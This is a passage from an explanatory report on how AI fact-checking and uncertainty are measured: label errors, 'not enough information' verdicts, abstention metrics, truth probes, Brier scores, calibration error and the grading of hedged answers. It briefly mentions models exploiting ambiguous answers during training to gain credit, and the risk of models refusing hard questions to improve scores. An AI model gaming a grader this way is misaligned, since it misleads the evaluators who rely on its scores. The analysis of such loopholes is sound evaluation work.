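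The same method may also have biased the new ranking. The researchers looked for label errors only where at least one of the four models disagreed with the label, so an error that all four shared would have stayed in the data. The cleaning could therefore favor a model that reasons like those four over MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking, which removes the most direct advantage, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. MiniCheck's fall is good evidence that label errors can change a ranking, but the exact size of the fall is less reliable.

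Seo and colleagues also caution that the combined figure of 16% doesn't apply to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples. The rate in those benchmarks could be higher or lower.

Adding worked examples to the prompt is a fairly easy way to reduce misunderstandings about labels. Nine examples raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7 and helped nearly every other model. A short definition leaves many borderline cases open, and examples show a model how to treat them. Examples would probably also help with "Half True", because its definition alone leaves even more room for interpretation.

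### Reading a low score on a fine scale

Low accuracy on a five-step scale can mean that a model confuses truth with falsehood, that it can tell them apart but draws the lines between neighbouring ratings differently, or that the reference ratings are unreliable. Comparing results on different scales helps to separate these explanations, which accuracy alone can't do.

Llama 3.3 70B matched 40.5% of PolitiFact's ratings on a five-step scale and 73.4% on a two-step scale. If its answers on the two scales were consistent, it gave about 33% of the claims the wrong rating but on the correct side of the true/false line, and about 27% a rating on the wrong side. Roughly speaking, slightly more than half of its errors on the five-step scale were therefore errors of degree. Some of the other errors were also off by only one step, because rating a Half True claim Mostly False crosses the true/false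 line.

A full table comparing the model's ratings with the correct ones would give an exact count instead of this estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues published the ratings that Mistral gave most often to each type of statement, which show that it rarely mistook False for True.

An evaluator would also need a second fact-checker's ratings of the same claims to judge the errors of degree. A model that scores 60% is doing about as well as can be expected if professionals match each other's exact ratings about 64% of the time, as in the illustration based on Lim's kappa, but it is doing badly if they match 90% of the time. Sahitaj and colleagues had only PolitiFact's ratings, so the 40.5% can't be compared with a human score on the same claims.

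Errors across the true/false line are harder to excuse, because fact-checkers rarely contradict each other on whether a claim is basically true. Even with search results, the best Llama model put more than a quarter of the claims on the wrong side of that line. Disagreement over where Half True belongs could account for some of these errors, but probably not most.

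## The "not enough information" verdict in AI fact-checking

A fact-checker who cannot tell whether a claim is true or false needs another verdict. In tests of AI fact-checking, this verdict is called "not enough information", "unverifiable", "no verdict" or "other", and it covers three situations: the documents supplied with the claim don't settle it, no available evidence settles it, or the model doesn't know the answer.

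Take the mayoral candidate's claim that burglaries in the town doubled last year, and suppose that the model never saw the local crime figures in training. Leaving aside whether the claim is misleading, the correct label depends on what the label describes:

| Situation | Label for the supplied evidence | Label for all available evidence | Label for the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads an article about the police budget, and the burglary figures are on the police website | Not enough information | Supported | Unknown |
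| The model reads the burglary figures | Supported | Supported | Unknown before reading |
| The model reads the budget article, and nobody ever counted the burglaries | Not enough information | Not enough information | Unknown |

In the first row, "not enough information" is correct if it means that the article does not settle the claim or that the model does not know the answer, but incorrect if it means that no evidence anywhere settles the claim. Whether the model gets the point depends on which meaning the test uses, and many tests leave this undefined.

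### How benchmarks produce the label

FEVER's NotEnoughInfo label applies to any claim that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, even if a newspaper settled it years ago. The benchmark pairs such claims with text that doesn't settle them, and the choice of text affects the difficulty. If the passage is about an unrelated subject, a model only has to detect the mismatch. The Shakira example is harder because the sentence seems to refute the claim.

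AVeriTeC's "not enough evidence" label is closer to a statement about all available evidence, since the dataset takes its claims from real fact-checks and its evidence from the web. In practice, the label means that the annotators didn't find enough evidence, not that none exists. Disputed and misleading claims go under a separate label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, since they don't lack evidence.

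Max Glockner and colleagues argued in 2022 that real misinformation often lacks direct counter-evidence. If someone invents a secret meeting between two politicians, for example, there is unlikely to be a document stating that it never took place. A fact-checker may still call the claim false after tracing it to a satirical website. A model that only compares the claim with documents has no such grounds and may reasonably answer "not enough information".

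Researchers have to decide whether a lack of support makes a claim false. Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, told annotators to treat phrases such as "no evidence" as signs of a "false" verdict. In one example, a Llama model assessed the claim that a leaked email proves collusion between the Clinton Foundation and the comedian John Oliver. The model called it false because no credible evidence supported it, and the annotators recorded "false". That verdict is sensible for a sensational accusation, but under FEVER's rules the same reasoning would lead to NotEnoughInfo.

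### Claims that lack context

Sometimes the claim itself lacks the information needed to judge it. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, built a dataset called LIAR-New from 1,957 statements that PolitiFact had checked, nearly all between October 2021 and November 2022. Three annotators sorted the statements by whether a reader could judge them without more context, labelling 927 Possible, 581 Hard and 449 Impossible.

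An Impossible statement either is missing context that the reader cannot recover or makes no claim at all. "The senator said the earth is flat" is impossible to check without knowing which senator. The older LIAR dataset, also drawn from PolitiFact, includes "On banning earmarks", which is only a heading.

PolitiFact nevertheless rated all 449 Impossible statements, because its journalists knew who had spoken and in what context. "Impossible" therefore describes the text given to the model, and says nothing about whether evidence exists. Researchers can still score a model on these statements by comparing its answers with PolitiFact's ratings:

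| Model and format | Possible | Hard | Impossible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, true or false | 91.0% | 74.0% | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, true or false | 79.4% | 63.9% | 83.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 with an "uncertain" option, attempted statements only | 94.4% | 86.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |

RoBERTa-large, a smaller and older model trained on LIAR, did best on the statements that nobody could judge from the text. Pelrine and colleagues suspect that it relied on patterns peculiar to the dataset. One likely pattern is that about 85% of the statements have one of PolitiFact's three lowest ratings, so a model that usually answers "false" will score well. These results are from 2023 and the models are now obsolete, but any test that forces a choice on such statements has the same weakness.

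When given the option to answer "uncertain", GPT-4 did so for 906 statements: 306 Impossible, 352 Hard and 248 Possible. The 306 were more than two-thirds of all the Impossible statements but only a third of the "uncertain" answers. The prompt offered the option both for uncertainty and for missing context, so the count doesn't show which reason applied. Some of the Possible statements may have concerned events that GPT-4 had not learned about.

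The increase in accuracy from 81.2% to 92.3% also doesn't account for the correct answers GPT-4 lost by declining. The experiments excluded 27 statements from September 2021, leaving about 1,930. GPT-4 judged about 49% of those correctly when it could decline and 81% when it had to choose. It avoided roughly 280 errors but lost 620 correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the option raises the average score only when an error loses more than about 2.2 points. However, some of the lost answers were lucky guesses about Impossible statements, and losing those does little harm.

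The language of a claim can also change the number of non-responses. When the researchers asked GPT-4, with instructions in English, for a truth score from 0 to 100, it declined to score 107 statements translated into French but fewer than ten in the original English. Most of the 107 were Impossible or Hard, so the caution GPT-4 showed in French would often have been appropriate in English too.

### Adding earlier fact-checks

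If a model answers "unverifiable" because it lacks evidence, giving it evidence should change the answer. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System*, tested this on 1,000 social media posts in ten languages. They used the linked fact-checks to label 880 posts false, 55 true and 65 unverifiable. Some models received only the post, and others also received earlier fact-checks that a search program had found, with summaries and ratings.

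The researchers reported macro F-scores, which are unweighted averages of the F-scores for the three labels. Mistral Large's score rose from 26.5 without the fact-checks to 63.1 with them, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 30.3 to 52.6. Without the fact-checks, both models scored below the 31.2 that a program would get by calling every post false.

The "unverifiable" label here records what fact-checkers concluded, but a model without their articles can easily use it to mark its own lack of information. A model that answers "unverifiable" because it doesn't recognise a false post loses credit, even though the answer accurately reports that lack. The published averages don't show how often this happened.

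Much of the improvement may also come from models copying the fact-checkers' ratings, which were included in the retrieved material. The correct labels came from fact-checks of the same posts, so a model could copy the rating whenever the search found the right article. Copying is useful for spotting a rumour that someone has already checked, but the improvement is then poor evidence that a model can judge whether new evidence is sufficient.

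The results show little about the "unverifiable" label on its own. Mistral Large's recall, the share of a label's posts that it found, averaged 61.6% across the three labels. Even if it found every false post, its average recall for the other two labels would still be about 42%. It could have found most of the true posts and few of the unverifiable ones, or the reverse. Fifty of the 65 unverifiable posts were in Spanish or Portuguese, so the result for that label also depends heavily on those two languages.

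A small category can have a large effect on a macro F-score. Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4 on English articles with three truth ratings and a poorly defined "other" label, and counted every "other" article as an error. When they removed those articles, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.4%, while its macro F-score rose from 42.8 to 58.6.

### How GPT-4o came first while declining 43% of claims

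The third answer served a different purpose in Saju and colleagues' test of 61,514 claims. The models checked the claims from memory and could answer "true", "false" or, if they couldn't decide, "no verdict". The reference labels were only true and false, so "no verdict" could never match a label. GPT-4o answered "no verdict" for 43% of the claims and still had the highest published accuracy.

That accuracy can only cover the claims GPT-4o classified, and a follow-up test supports this reading. In that test, GPT-4o gave verdicts on 917 of 1,970 claims about events after its training data ended. Its reported accuracy of 83.5% corresponds to 766 correct answers out of those 917, but it was right on only 38.9% of all 1,970 claims.

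The same calculation for the main test changes the ranking:

| Model | Published accuracy | No verdict | Correct, out of all claims | Wrong, out of all claims | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.4% | 16.6% | 57.9% | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57.2% | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% | 6.8% |
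| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 29.5% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o falls from first to third when declined claims count as not correct. It is second on the net score, and it overtakes GPT-3.5 once the penalty for an error exceeds about 1.6 points. With a three-point penalty, all five models score below zero, so a program that always answered "no verdict" would beat them. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B use the accuracy in the paper's results section, which is about one point higher than the one in its introduction.

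GPT-4o's caution may partly reflect gaps in its training data. On 3,033 newer claims, from August 2024 to February 2025, its share of "no verdict" answers rose to 51.6%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 16.6% to 34.7%. This would be expected if the models withheld verdicts more often on events missing from their training data.

Other non-responses had a different cause. One item in the dataset was an Italian phrase meaning "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". It makes no claim, yet its reference label was Mostly True, probably because the label belonged to a statement below this heading in the article. All five models answered "no verdict", which seems right, but the recalculated accuracy counts their answers as failures. The researchers had used language models to filter out unverifiable claims, but the filter evidently missed this one.

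Partly true claims create another difficulty, because the researchers counted "partly false/misleading" as false but didn't tell the models to do so in the prompt. A model that judged a claim half true might therefore choose "no verdict" as the least inaccurate of the three answers. The setup also mattered, since a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own server declined claims less often than the version they reached through an online service.

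### Measures that disagree about caution

Qazi and colleagues measured caution and correctness separately, which makes the trade-off easier to see. They tested nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The 5,000 claims were in 47 languages and came from 174 fact-checking organisations. They kept only claims clearly rated true (2,033) or false (2,967), so "other" was never the correct verdict.

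Three of the prompts were ordinary questions in the language of the claim, such as "Is this true?" The fourth, in English, told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to answer "true" or "false" only when absolutely certain. Two annotators sorted the free-text replies to the ordinary questions into true, false and other. "Likely true", "partly true", "I can't verify this" and irrelevant replies counted as other.

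They call coverage the "certainty rate" and report it alongside selective accuracy. Their third measure, abstention-friendly accuracy, counts a reply as successful if it is either correct or "other":

abstention-friendly accuracy = (correct + other)/all claims = 1 − error rate.

A program that answered "other" to everything would score 100% on this measure, as "no comment" does for truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

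The published figures for the fact-checker prompt allow a comparison of three models. Llama 2 7B's selective accuracy is approximate, and several of the other values follow from the published coverage and selective accuracy:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 38% | 72% | 88% |
| Selective accuracy | 89% | 84% | About 60% |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | 96% | 88% | About 65% |
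| Accuracy, out of all claims | 34% | 61% | About 53% |

GPT-4o ranks first on selective accuracy and abstention-friendly accuracy, o1-preview on accuracy, and Llama on coverage. GPT-4o's lead over o1-preview in selective accuracy wasn't statistically significant on the claims that both answered. O1-preview's lead over GPT-4o in coverage was significant, and it is large enough to give o1-preview the higher average score unless the penalty for an error is more than about 3.6 points.

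Calling every claim false would give 59.3% accuracy with full coverage, about the same as Llama's selective accuracy. Because abstentions count against it, o1-preview scores only slightly higher, at 61%, but its 84% selective accuracy shows that it was much more useful than always answering "false".

Qazi and colleagues describe a "confidence paradox" in which small models are confident but often wrong, while large ones are accurate but hesitant. They compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability. The comparison depends on treating coverage as a measure of confidence, which their own counts give reason to doubt.

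Mistral 7B gave a clear verdict on 40% of the claims when asked "Is this false?" and on 98% under the fact-checker prompt, even though that prompt demanded absolute certainty. GPT-3.5 went the other way, from 61% when asked "Is this true or false?" to 37% under the fact-checker prompt. GPT-4o gave a clear verdict on 44% of the claims when asked "Is this false?", slightly more than the small Mistral model. Each model's knowledge was the same under every prompt, so coverage, the share of claims given a clear verdict, depends on how a model follows instructions and words its answers, and is at best a rough guide to confidence.

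The choice of measure also affects conclusions about fairness. The researchers compared 1,000 claims about the Global North with 1,000 about the Global South. GPT-4o gave verdicts on 509 of the northern claims and only 224 of the southern ones. Its selective accuracy was somewhat lower for the South, though not significantly. Its abstention-friendly accuracy was higher for the South, even though a fact-checker there would have received fewer than half as many verdicts.

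### Looking for "unknown" inside a model

A model's written reply may not match the information it holds, so some researchers examine its internal states instead. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Researchers can feed it labeled sentences and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those numbers. Most probes for truth use only two labels, true and false.

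*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that two labels, "true" and "false", are too few. One of its test sentences places the invented city of Staakess in the invented country of Marbate. A model can't have learned whether this is true, but a two-way probe has to label it one or the other.

They trace the problem to an assumption about how a model represents truth. Let K be the model's knowledge and φ a statement. Two-way probes assume that

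support for φ given K = 1 − support for "not φ" given K.

If support for a statement is only 0.1, this formula gives its negation 0.9, so the probe labels the statement false. But a model that knows nothing about the subject may give little support to either the statement or its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore call a statement true if its own support reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short. With both thresholds at 0.7, a statement is neither if it and its negation each have support of 0.1.

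A score of 0.5 from a two-way probe is an ambiguous sign of ignorance, because it may also mean that the probe can't read the model's internal state. Most probes produce scores that aren't calibrated probabilities anyway. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that existing probes often confidently classify "neither" statements as true or false, when a score near the middle would be appropriate.

The labels used to train a probe should also depend on what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but for a model that has never encountered Bissau, the right label is "neither" true nor false. If the labels are based only on the facts, the probe may learn to track human knowledge instead of what the model has learned.

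One alternative method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", then combines their results into three probabilities. It uses conformal prediction, so an uncertain result can contain more than one label. In tests on 16 open models, researchers found a third signal distinct from both truth and falsehood.

This is evidence that "unknown" can correspond to a signal inside the model as well as a phrase in its output. It doesn't show that the signal controls the output, and a model could have the signal and still guess. Invented names also make the test easier, because a probe might respond to unfamiliar words instead of missing knowledge. Real but obscure towns would be a harder test, but researchers would have to establish what each model had learned about them.

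### What a study needs to report

A study should state whether "unknown" refers to the supplied evidence, all available evidence or the model's knowledge, and give the same definition to the annotators and the model. It should also report what evidence each of them saw. If the annotators read a full fact-check and the model read one sentence, the model may be marked wrong for answering "not enough information" even though that was a good answer given what it saw.

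The most useful result is a full table of the model's verdicts against the reference labels. Suppose a dataset has 20 unsettled claims and two systems each answer "unknown" 20 times. One may have given that answer to all 20 unsettled claims, while the other gave it to 20 easy claims and called the unsettled ones true or false. Both systems have the same coverage, and only the table shows the difference.

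Accuracy figures need a stated denominator and a coverage figure. Readers also need the scores of programs that always answer "false" or always answer "unknown", since either can score surprisingly well on the wrong measure. The exact prompt and the rules for classifying partial or hedged replies matter just as much, as Mistral 7B's jump from 40% to 98% coverage shows.

Finally, researchers can ask a model for its best guess on every claim it declined to judge, as Zong and colleagues did with factual questions. Without such a test, GPT-4o's accuracy on the 61,514 claims, with guesses included, could be anywhere from 42%, if every guess were wrong, to 85%, if every guess were right.

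## Stated confidence and qualified answers

An evaluator can ask an AI system how likely its answer is to be correct and score that probability, instead of offering "I don't know" as an answer. This keeps information that an abstention loses. A model that is 45% confident in its answer and one that is only guessing may both reply "I don't know", but they would state different probabilities. People with different needs can also use the same results by applying their own confidence thresholds afterwards.

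Evaluators usually score stated probabilities with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting and dates from 1950. The evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, and squares the result. A claim given a probability of 0.7 therefore scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all claims, so lower is better.

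A system can't lower its expected loss by misreporting its confidence. If it believes that a claim has a probability p of being true but reports q, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p. With a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's actual belief minimizes the expected loss. A rule can look reasonable without being proper. If the loss were the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected loss would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, which would encourage exaggeration.

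The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as honest confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right but had a similar Brier score of 0.105.

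If Gemini had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.143. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Judging each question separately therefore cut the volunteer's loss by half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter. One volunteer is little evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows that almost equal Brier scores can come from different mixtures of knowledge and self-assessment. The paper also concludes that Gemini, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated. That conclusion is shaky because Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first, also scored 0.103 to three decimals.

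### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration without rewarding accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each. In each bin, the evaluator compares the average confidence with the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin/all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

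A model that answers 20 questions might produce these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 15 points |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.15. With only two bins, 0–50% and 50–100%, all 20 answers would fall into the upper one. Average confidence and accuracy there are both 75%, so the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel out and the ECE would be zero. The Brier score doesn't use bins, so it is 0.21 either way.

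A model can also be perfectly calibrated without helping users decide which answers to trust. If it is right on 75% of its answers and states 75% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Why calibration error does not measure hallucination

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error, which its makers describe as a loose indicator of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues reject that reading by considering two models that state 0% confidence in every answer. One answers every question wrongly, so it has no calibration error although it hallucinates every time. The other answers every question correctly, so it has a calibration error of 100% although it never hallucinates.

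The Brier score has the same weakness, with a loss of 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The weakness appears only when a model rates its own answers. In fact-checking, a model that gives 0% to somebody else's false claim has done the task correctly, but in question answering, a model that gives 0% to its own false answer has labelled it correctly and still failed to answer the question.

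Calibration is still worth measuring because a program can act on stated confidence. It can withhold answers below a threshold, send the question to a stronger model or ask a person to check. With such a filter, users would see neither the first model's false answers nor the second model's correct ones. Kalai and colleagues accept that confidence ratings can be useful but point out that withholding a doubtful answer is often better than showing it with a warning, particularly to users who ignore warnings. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects its output.

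### How the method of asking changes the result

Measured calibration depends heavily on how an evaluator obtains the confidence figure. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared several methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They first read the token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns internally to the letters A to D. They then put each option to the model separately and recorded the internal probability of the word "true", or asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

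These are the calibration errors for the chat versions of six open models:

| Model | Token probability of the letter | Token probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
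| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The stated percentages have very large errors, but these are not comparable with the errors in most other studies because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that rated every option 100% would have an error of 0.75, and Gemma 3 4B comes close to that. The letter probabilities have an advantage under this scoring because they can't add up to more than 100%, while four separate percentages can add up to 400%.

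The probability of "true" is a fairer comparison for the stated percentages because the model rated the options one at a time in both cases. This probability had a lower error than the stated percentage for all six models. The verbal scale did better than the percentage for five of the six, even though the researchers spaced its seven phrases evenly between 0 and 1.

Other studies disagree on whether internal or stated confidence is better. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated for chat models, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues acknowledge. In prompt experiments on short factual questions from PopQA, Zong and colleagues found the reverse for Llama 3 8B, whose calibration error was 0.44 with token probabilities and 0.53 with stated confidence. The best method seems to depend on the model and the task, and many commercial models don't give users token probabilities.

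A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were more confident in an answer presented as their own, by 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and by 27 points when they used the verbal scale. At most one of the four options could have been the model's actual choice, so the effect comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

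### Scales and answer options

Most tests ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, but models use few of its values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. GPT-5.2's most frequent rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those were right.

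Ratings this concentrated make ECE unreliable, because most of the bins are nearly empty. Dai and Wang therefore measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the best separation that the model's performance on the task would allow. On this measure, where 1 is ideal, every model scored higher with a scale from 0 to 20 than with the usual one. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worse than either.

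Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 78% of all its answers and 79% of those it rated 100, so its top rating carried almost no information. Yet the paper reports an AUROC of 0.79, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The other figures would limit the AUROC to about 0.6 on a single test. Averaging over three tests could explain part of the gap, but the small gains from the 0–20 scale need confirmation.

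Asking models about alternative answers can also improve calibration. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, and that asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the calibration error. Wang and colleagues (2025) had models divide 100% among the candidate answers. This improved calibration on several tests with fixed answers, especially for small models, but worsened it for Qwen3-4B on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

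Switching from multiple choice to free answers can change measured calibration even if a model's knowledge and stated confidence stay the same. For example, a model might know 40 of 100 answers, guess the rest and state an average confidence of 70%. With four options per question, about 15 of its 60 guesses will be right, so its accuracy is about 55% and it is overconfident by about 15 points. With free answers, hardly any guesses will be right, so its accuracy is about 40% and it is overconfident by about 30 points.

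Answer options can also contain clues. ConfidenceBench has a category of "unknowable" questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. The better models often stated 25% confidence, the value the prompt gave for a random guess, but were right considerably more often.

Results from separate studies can't isolate the effect of question format. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367 on ConfidenceBench's multiple-choice questions and 0.381 on PopQA's short-answer questions, where Zong and colleagues asked for confidence without the rest of their I-CALM prompt. The scores are close, but the questions were different, and a proper comparison would use the same questions in both formats.

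### Confidence on questions the model declines

An evaluator who lets a model abstain must decide whether to measure calibration on all questions or only on those it attempted. Zong and colleagues did both, since they also asked for a best guess and a confidence rating after each abstention. With the I-CALM prompt, the calibration errors were:

| Model | Attempted questions only | All questions |
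|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.147 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.308 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.497 | 0.446 |

Leaving out the declined questions improved Gemini's score but worsened the other two models' scores. GPT-5 mini's guesses after abstaining were mostly wrong, but it usually rated its confidence in them between 10% and 40%, which was fairly realistic. A score based only on attempted questions gives it no credit for those ratings.

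ffrench-Constant and colleagues worried about the opposite case, in which a model improves its calibration by refusing the hardest questions. They therefore scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which has an expected loss of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models had a worse average than that, so they would have improved their scores by refusing everything.

The rule also scores a model that refuses for policy reasons as if it didn't know the answer. Most of the refusals came on questions about exact words in well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A model that could recall the fifth word of a *Harry Potter* chapter but declined to reproduce it would get the same score as a model that was guessing.

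### Grading "It was probably 1867"

People rarely express doubt as a percentage, and chatbots usually don't either unless someone asks. A grader then has to decide what to do with an answer such as "It was probably 1867". These are the points it would earn under three rules:

| Rule | If 1867 is right | If 1867 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, incorrect or not attempted, with L = 1 | 1 | −1 |
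| Partial credit, with "probably" read as 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The first two rules ignore the word "probably", so "It was 1867" would score the same as "It was probably 1867". The partial-credit rule is 1 minus the Brier loss. If a plain statement counts as 100% confidence under this rule, "It was 1867" scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and adding "probably" raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below 85%.

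Partial credit requires someone to decide that "probably" means, say, 70%, although other readers might take it to mean 60% or 90%. It is also vulnerable to the first limiting case described by Kalai and colleagues, since "It was 1867, but that is almost certainly wrong" would earn nearly full marks if 1867 were wrong. Evaluators who use partial credit therefore need to report accuracy as well.

Several later studies keep SimpleQA's rule that a hedge doesn't change the grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) and *SealQA* (2025), a test of models with web search, both use SimpleQA's grading template. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the grader to ignore "linguistic cues" and to count even a random guess as an attempt.

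A reply that names several candidates is harder to grade. "It was 1867 or 1868" contains the right year if either is correct. In SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues instruct the grader to mark replies that run through various guesses as not attempted, so that models can't gain credit by listing possibilities. This closes a loophole similar to the one exploited through ambiguous answers during KARL's training.

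Graders don't always follow such instructions. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had already graded. The researchers then asked five language models whether each answer was correct. On 1,000 answers from GPT-4, two of the graders did as follows:

| Grader and wording | Correct answers marked correct | Wrong answers marked wrong | Accuracy GPT-4 appears to have |
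|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 95.0% | 46.8% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, hedged | 47.8% | 87.2% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B, plain | 94.8% | 67.9% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B, hedged | 91.8% | 76.2% | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates and the 844 answers that people had judged correct. GPT-4's real accuracy was 84% in every row, but a few added words would lead the smaller grader to cut its apparent accuracy by more than half. The grader caught more wrong answers only because it marked many more answers wrong overall. The wording did not affect human graders.

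These graders are now old, and the effect was much smaller in the larger Llama model. Still, training a model with a biased grader would teach it to sound certain, even if the written scoring rule treats hedged and plain answers alike.

### Matching words to confidence

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues introduced the term linguistic calibration in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2022). A model is linguistically calibrated if the confidence it expresses in words matches how often it is right. For instance, answers that begin with "I'm fairly sure" should be right more often than those that begin with "I would guess". Kalai and colleagues cite this work when they call for benchmarks that go beyond correct, incorrect and abstained.

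Band and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to long texts, training models to express uncertainty in ways that help readers make decisions. A biography might then state a person's birthplace without qualification but say that the birth date is uncertain, a distinction that a single grade or percentage for the whole biography couldn't show.

Yona and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model's wording faithfully expresses its internal uncertainty, regardless of whether its answers are accurate. If a model gives the year 1867 in six attempts out of ten and other years in the rest, "It was definitely 1867" is unfaithful even if the year is right. A flat statement would be faithful if the model gave 1867 every time, even if the year were wrong. A model that gives false answers consistently and confidently can therefore pass a test of faithfulness and fail one of calibration.

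*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) cites Yona and colleagues and Ji and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models' verbal and internal uncertainty agree only moderately. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found a persistent gap between models' internal probabilities and the confidence users inferred from the models' ordinary explanations.

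### Do hedges carry information?

Supporters of hedged answers argue that a forced verdict discards useful information about uncertainty. A historian who reads "probably 1867" instead of "1867" knows to check the date. Critics reply that a model could attach "probably" to every answer so that none would count as fully wrong. Both are right about some hedges, and an evaluator can tell informative hedges from empty ones by checking whether hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones.

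Imagine a model that answers 50 questions on familiar subjects, with 48 right, and 50 on obscure subjects, with 22 right. The table reads "probably" as 70% and a plain answer as 100%:

| Where the model adds "probably" | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 70% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Every answer | 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Obscure subjects only | 70% | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Familiar subjects only | 70% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

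Right-or-wrong grading can't distinguish the four policies. Well-placed hedges improve the Brier score, but hedging every answer gives most of the same improvement. Hedging every answer doesn't improve the AUROC, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

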